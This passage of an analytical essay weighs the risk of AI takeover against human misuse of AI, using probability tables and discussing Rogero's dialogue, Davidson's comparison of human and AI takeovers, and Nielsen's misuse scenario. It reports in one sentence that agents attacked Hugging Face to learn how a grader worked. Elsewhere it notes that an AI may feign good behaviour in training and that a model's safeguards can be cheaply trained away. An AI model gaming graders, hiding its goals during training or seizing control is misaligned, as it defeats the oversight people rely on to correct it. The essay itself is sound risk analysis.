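| 0.02 a year | 78% | 20% | 90% | 26% |
| 0.04 a year | 84% | 21% | 88% | 10% |

All the chances are over ten years. In the bottom row, the chances for misaligned AI and misuse add up to 105%, while the chance of any catastrophe is 88%, because adding them counts every joint catastrophe twice.

A 90% estimate for misaligned AI limits the other pathways to 10% only if it excludes joint catastrophes, and few published estimates specify whether they do. If joint catastrophes count, someone can consistently be 90% sure that misaligned AI will be involved in the first catastrophe and 90% sure that human misuse will be involved in it too.

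Progress on alignment can raise or lower the chance of a misuse catastrophe. If the pathways are separate, solving alignment raises it from 18% to 39%, because no takeover can come first. In the bottom row, solving alignment lowers it from 21% to 10%, because most misuse catastrophes needed a misaligned AI. It would not fall this way if the joint catastrophes were all like the president's coup, which an aligned AI would have carried out just as well.

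We can still compare how much removing each cause would reduce the risk. In the bottom row, eliminating misuse would lower the chance of any catastrophe from 88% to 80%, while solving alignment would lower it to 10%. Misalignment would deserve more of the effort in that example because its hazard is larger, not because it would occur before misuse. For a joint catastrophe, asking which of the two would come first makes no sense, and a high probability of one is no reason to assign a low probability to the other.

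## The separate argument that misuse needs an AI that obeys

Someone can also rank misalignment first without claiming that it comes early, leaves nobody able to act or lasts forever. This argument starts from the fact that nobody can rule through a superintelligence that doesn't obey them. Alexander was making the same point when he said that any control over the first superintelligence would be a victory. In full, the argument is:

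1. A person who wants to rule through a superintelligence has to get it to do what they want.
2. That requires solving most of the alignment problem, and nobody has done so.
3. If someone builds a superintelligence anyway, it will pursue other goals, and the would-be ruler will lose power along with everyone else.
4. So nobody can rule permanently through a superintelligence unless somebody solves alignment first.

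This is exclusion rather than preemption, because permanent rule requires a superintelligence that obeys its builders, and one that obeys them would not take over against their will. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the builders of the first superintelligence can make it obey them, and a 30% chance that they would then use it to seize power permanently. The chance of permanent rule is 3% regardless of whether the superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2060. If alignment research raised the chance of obedience to 50%, the chance of permanent rule would rise to 15%.

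### Rogero's dialogue

The most detailed defence of steps 1 and 2 is *A conversation on concentration of power*, a dialogue that Joe Rogero posted in April 2026. Rogero works on MIRI's communications team and based the dialogue on real conversations. A character called Norm worries that a few technologists will build superintelligence and rule the world forever, while one called Joe thinks this is possible but very unlikely. Joe agrees that weaker AI already threatens to concentrate power, through surveillance and censorship for example, so his argument is only about superintelligence.

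The two imagine that Elon Musk has a superintelligence that does whatever he wants, and Norm answers on the AI's behalf. First they consider an AI that follows its orders literally. Musk tells it to make Mars habitable. That takes enormous resources, and the nearest large supply is Earth, so the AI uses up Earth. Musk could add an order to leave enough for people to live comfortably, but the AI would still have to decide how much is enough. Some decisions would be left to the AI however many orders he gave.

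Norm then suggests an AI that does what Musk means. It would have to know whether he would give up half of California's redwoods to reach Mars a few months sooner, and how he weighs speed against risk and the law. It could ask him about every choice like this, which would slow it down enormously, or it could predict his answers. To predict them well, it would need an extremely accurate model of him, including how he would react to things he has never thought about.

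Even a perfect model would not be enough, because people contradict themselves. Musk might give opposite answers to the same question depending on how the AI phrased it. He might give an order while drunk and regret it the next morning. The AI also changes what he wants just by talking to him. If it obeys him whatever his state of mind, it has a reason to steer him towards demands that are easy to satisfy. Joe thinks the AI would end up controlling Musk like a puppet.

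To avoid that, the AI would have to care about what Musk would want on reflection, including what sort of person he would want to become. Norm recognises this as *coherent extrapolated volition*, an old proposal for aligning AI with what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Here it would apply to one man. So an AI serving a dictator well would need nearly everything that an AI serving humanity would need.

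Joe admits there may be something in between, such as an AI that satisfies a ruler's petty wishes without ruining him. But he thinks it would be very hard to build one on purpose, and that an AI with almost the right goals would still be disastrous. He therefore expects that in most attempts "the creator and everyone else die". If somebody did solve alignment completely, he would worry about power concentration, because even though an average person might make a tolerable ruler, a cruel one could ruin the future.

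The dialogue makes a good case that a superintelligence with a vague, enormous task needs more than obedience. But some of the failures it describes are failures only for the ruler. If an AI carries out every drunken order, the ruler may wreck his own life and much that he values, but he keeps his power and everyone else still lives under a dictator. The dictatorship becomes an AI takeover only when the AI starts choosing his wishes for him.

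A dictator may also want much less than a habitable Mars. He might ask his AI only to find plotters, guard the palace and warn him before it acts. These orders leave fewer decisions to the AI, but an AI far more intelligent than he is could still carry them out in disastrous ways. The dialogue is more convincing about a ruler who hands the world over to a superintelligence than about one who gives it only narrow tasks.

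### Enough obedience for a coup

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make much the same argument. People cannot carry out a long plan through an AI they cannot reliably direct, so a dictator needs one that is sufficiently aligned with him. But they point out that alignment comes in degrees. Partial alignment might be too weak to prevent an AI takeover but strong enough to allow one catastrophic act of misuse.

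They also distinguish *static* alignment, in which an AI's goals match a person's goals now, from *dynamic* alignment, in which the AI's goals keep up when the person's change. Suppose a general and his AI both want to remove the government. Static alignment may be enough for the coup. Two years later the general wants to end a war with a neighbouring country, but the AI still has the goals it had on the day of the coup and keeps fighting.

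An AI may obey someone long enough for them to seize power but not long enough for them to keep it. If an AI has a 5% chance each year of ceasing to obey, it has a 95% chance of obeying throughout a year-long coup but only an 8% chance of obeying for fifty years. For a 90% chance of obedience over a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%. This supports the exclusion argument for permanent rule but not for coups. A general who overestimates his AI's loyalty might still try to seize power, and people would suffer under his regime until it failed.

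A coup or a police state may not require superintelligence, as Edson Reistad objected in a comment on the dialogue. The earlier comparison of capabilities showed that this is more plausible for a government that already holds power than for a few people starting a coup from an AI company.

It is harder to say whether weaker AI could make a regime permanent. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes one way this might happen. A government sets up intensive surveillance to stop rogue groups from building dangerous AI. The danger is real and the surveillance works, but officials gradually use it for other purposes and never give it up. Such a government would have good reason not to build a superintelligence, since it might lose control of one. It could rule for a very long time without anybody solving alignment.

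Step 4 rules out permanent rule *through* superintelligence, but this regime would rule by preventing superintelligence, and it would have to do so everywhere. If a rival country built a superintelligence, that AI might take over the world, or the rival might use it to overthrow the regime. Martin's first impression is that lasting, expansionist totalitarianism is less plausible than a destructive war involving AI, and that a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely than either a global dictatorship or permanent rule.

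### Aligned with whom

An AI can be perfectly aligned with its owners and still be terrible for everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group. If the group is a company's five directors, the AI has no reason to protect anyone else. If the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, the directors cannot use the AI against the public without changing its goals.

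So alignment does not have to lead to dictatorship, but the directors might be able to change the AI's goals. The techniques that train a model to refuse harmful requests can also train it to accept them, and whoever controls a model's training can usually use these techniques. Commercial pressure favors AI that does what its customers ask. Many safety researchers also want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it, but a thief or a dictator could use the same ability to redirect it.

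Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that AI with its own stable goals might be better at resisting such changes. A superintelligence determined not to serve a dictator would probably find ways to refuse, while a system that only carries out instructions would not refuse on its own. Making AI less independent may therefore reduce the danger of an AI takeover but increase the danger of misuse.

The owners of an obedient AI might not stay in control of it either. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, reports that security experts at major AI companies have told him the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated their companies and could take what it wanted. A thief would gain little from a superintelligence that nobody could control, but would get a usable weapon if the developers had solved most of the alignment problem.

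### One dangerous answer

A pathogen attack needs far less from an AI than permanent rule does. A terrorist needs correct answers to some technical questions, and perhaps help when an experiment fails. An AI that secretly wanted to take over the world could still give those answers, for instance because refusing or making obvious mistakes would raise suspicion. A narrow program with no goals of its own can help too, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a system that predicted new, highly toxic chemicals.

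A terrorist needs the AI to follow instructions and answer truthfully, and alignment techniques have made models much better at both. But models already follow instructions well enough to help with difficult scientific work, so terrorists would not have to wait for anyone to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Terrorists also don't need the AI to respect everything else they value. If an AI misunderstands how much of Earth its owner wants to keep, the owner loses something he cares about, but someone trying to kill as many people as possible has much less to lose from that mistake.

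In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) bases a broader argument on a case in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a highly contagious and lethal virus and help release it. Developers can train an AI to refuse, but Nielsen expects armies, open-source programmers and people who dislike any limit on knowledge to build AIs that don't. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to be far more helpful for making pandemic agents.

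Some people would make such a request. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. A historian Nielsen cites says police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and injured or otherwise affected thousands. Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

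Nielsen concludes that the basic danger is the power AI confers, whether people or a rogue AI uses it. There may be some cheap technology that could kill most of humanity, a possibility Bostrom calls the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Scientists might find it eventually, but superintelligence could find it much sooner. Nielsen thinks alignment research can even make matters worse, because it makes AI more profitable and so speeds up its development, but does little to protect the world from dangerous discoveries.

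The best reply, which Nielsen himself sets out, is that people have defences besides the AI's refusal. They can control laboratory equipment, check orders for dangerous genetic sequences, investigate suspicious groups and use AI to help do all of this. Societies have usually let new technologies develop and dealt with problems as they appeared. Nielsen expects this to work for a while, but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden advance. Even experts can fail to foresee one, as when Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Any defence may also take more resources than the attack.

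The reply is fairly strong for a pathogen, because a terrorist needs physical materials that governments can monitor. It is weaker for a technology nobody has thought of, since governments would not know what to monitor.

Nielsen's argument does not refute Rogero's, because it assumes that people can use a superintelligence. If superintelligence is as hard to control as Rogero thinks, the cultist will never be able to use it. But Nielsen's point applies to earlier systems that people can already direct. For those, a proponent cannot reply that misuse has to wait until alignment is solved, and has to rely on timing or other defences.

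### Human and AI takeovers compared

Suppose alignment succeeds and somebody uses an obedient superintelligence to take over the world. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) tentatively leans towards the view that this would be worse than a takeover by AI, contrary to what many people assume.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers try to reward AI for honesty and kindness and can watch it much more closely than any society watches its members. He thinks current models are already nicer than most people, and he expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

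Davidson then considers only people and AIs that would seize power, since a random one might not. If an AI takes over, its training has failed badly in at least one way, but the failure may be limited to its obedience. It might care about human welfare and still refuse to let people stop it. A human who seized the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI that took over to be too intelligent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might, although a ruler who listened to AI advisers could avoid them too.

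He acknowledges counterarguments. Some rulers are cruel because they fear rivals or want wealth, and a ruler with total security and abundance would have less reason to be cruel. Developers are also likely to train future AI mostly on tasks like programming, where automatic scoring rewards getting the job done. Such training might produce an AI that uses the future for something people would find worthless.

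In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Davidson's view is right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. Davidson agreed that difficulty affects how likely an AI takeover is, but asked whether it also affects how bad the takeover would be. Hubinger answered that it affects both, because the same failures that lead an AI to take over also make its values worse. He expected developers to rely more on training that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment much harder.

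Another commenter explained why we might learn little about an AI's values from a takeover. If alignment is hard, a capable AI will behave well in training whatever its goals are, because good behaviour earns high scores. We should then already expect its goals to be bad before any takeover, and a takeover would only confirm this.

One person thought AI was much more likely than people to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Another replied that past dictators needed other people, and that a ruler who could replace those people with AI companions might kill most of humanity. Unlike extinction, though, a dictatorship with survivors leaves some chance of a better future.

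Hubinger's objection seems right to me only as a condition on Davidson's conclusion, not as a reason to reject it.

In 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a grader worked. They were more like the score-seeking AI he feared than the benevolent AI Davidson described, although some agents refused to take part on moral grounds.

### Not knowing how hard alignment is

The exclusion argument and Davidson's comparison both depend on how hard alignment is. If alignment is hard, a person is unlikely to rule through superintelligence, and an AI takeover would probably be terrible. If it is easy, an AI takeover is less likely and perhaps less terrible, and a human takeover becomes a serious danger. The two takeovers exclude each other, but anyone who doesn't know how hard alignment is has to consider both.

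An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence. If alignment is hard, the AI has a 90% chance of taking over and a person has no chance. If alignment is easy, the AI has a 10% chance and a person has a 30% chance. Suppose also that an AI takeover does 100 units of harm if alignment is hard and 40 if it is easy, and that a human takeover does 60.

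| Chance that alignment is hard | AI takeover | Human takeover | Share of expected harm from human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 3% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 16% |
| 20% | 26% | 24% | 40% |

Someone who accepts every step of Rogero's argument can give little weight to permanent human rule through superintelligence if they are 90% sure that alignment is hard, but not if they think it equally likely to be hard or easy.

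Uncertainty also makes precautions more attractive if they don't reduce one danger by increasing another. Alignment research may reduce the danger from AI itself while increasing the danger that its owners misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many social measures avoid this trade-off, such as slowing a race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and making companies liable for harm. They expect these measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because society could do little to restrain a hostile superintelligence once it was released.

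The exclusion argument is therefore a good reason to expect that no one will rule permanently through superintelligence unless someone solves alignment. It doesn't apply to pathogen attacks, cyberattacks or coups carried out with earlier systems, so for those it still matters which catastrophe comes first.

In the worked example, suppose the other catastrophe's yearly hazard of 0.05 consists of 0.02 from people using superintelligence to seize permanent power and 0.03 from misuse and coups with earlier systems. If people prevent the misalignment catastrophe by making superintelligence obedient, the other catastrophe has a 39% chance of happening within ten years. If they prevent it by never building superintelligence, the chance is 26%, because only the hazard from earlier systems remains. If they don't prevent it, and it permanently rules out the other catastrophe, the chance is 12%. The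 drop from 39% to 26% occurs because people can't misuse superintelligence unless it obeys them. The further drop to 12% requires a misaligned AI to act before the terrorists and plotters do, leave none of them able to act, and never lose control.
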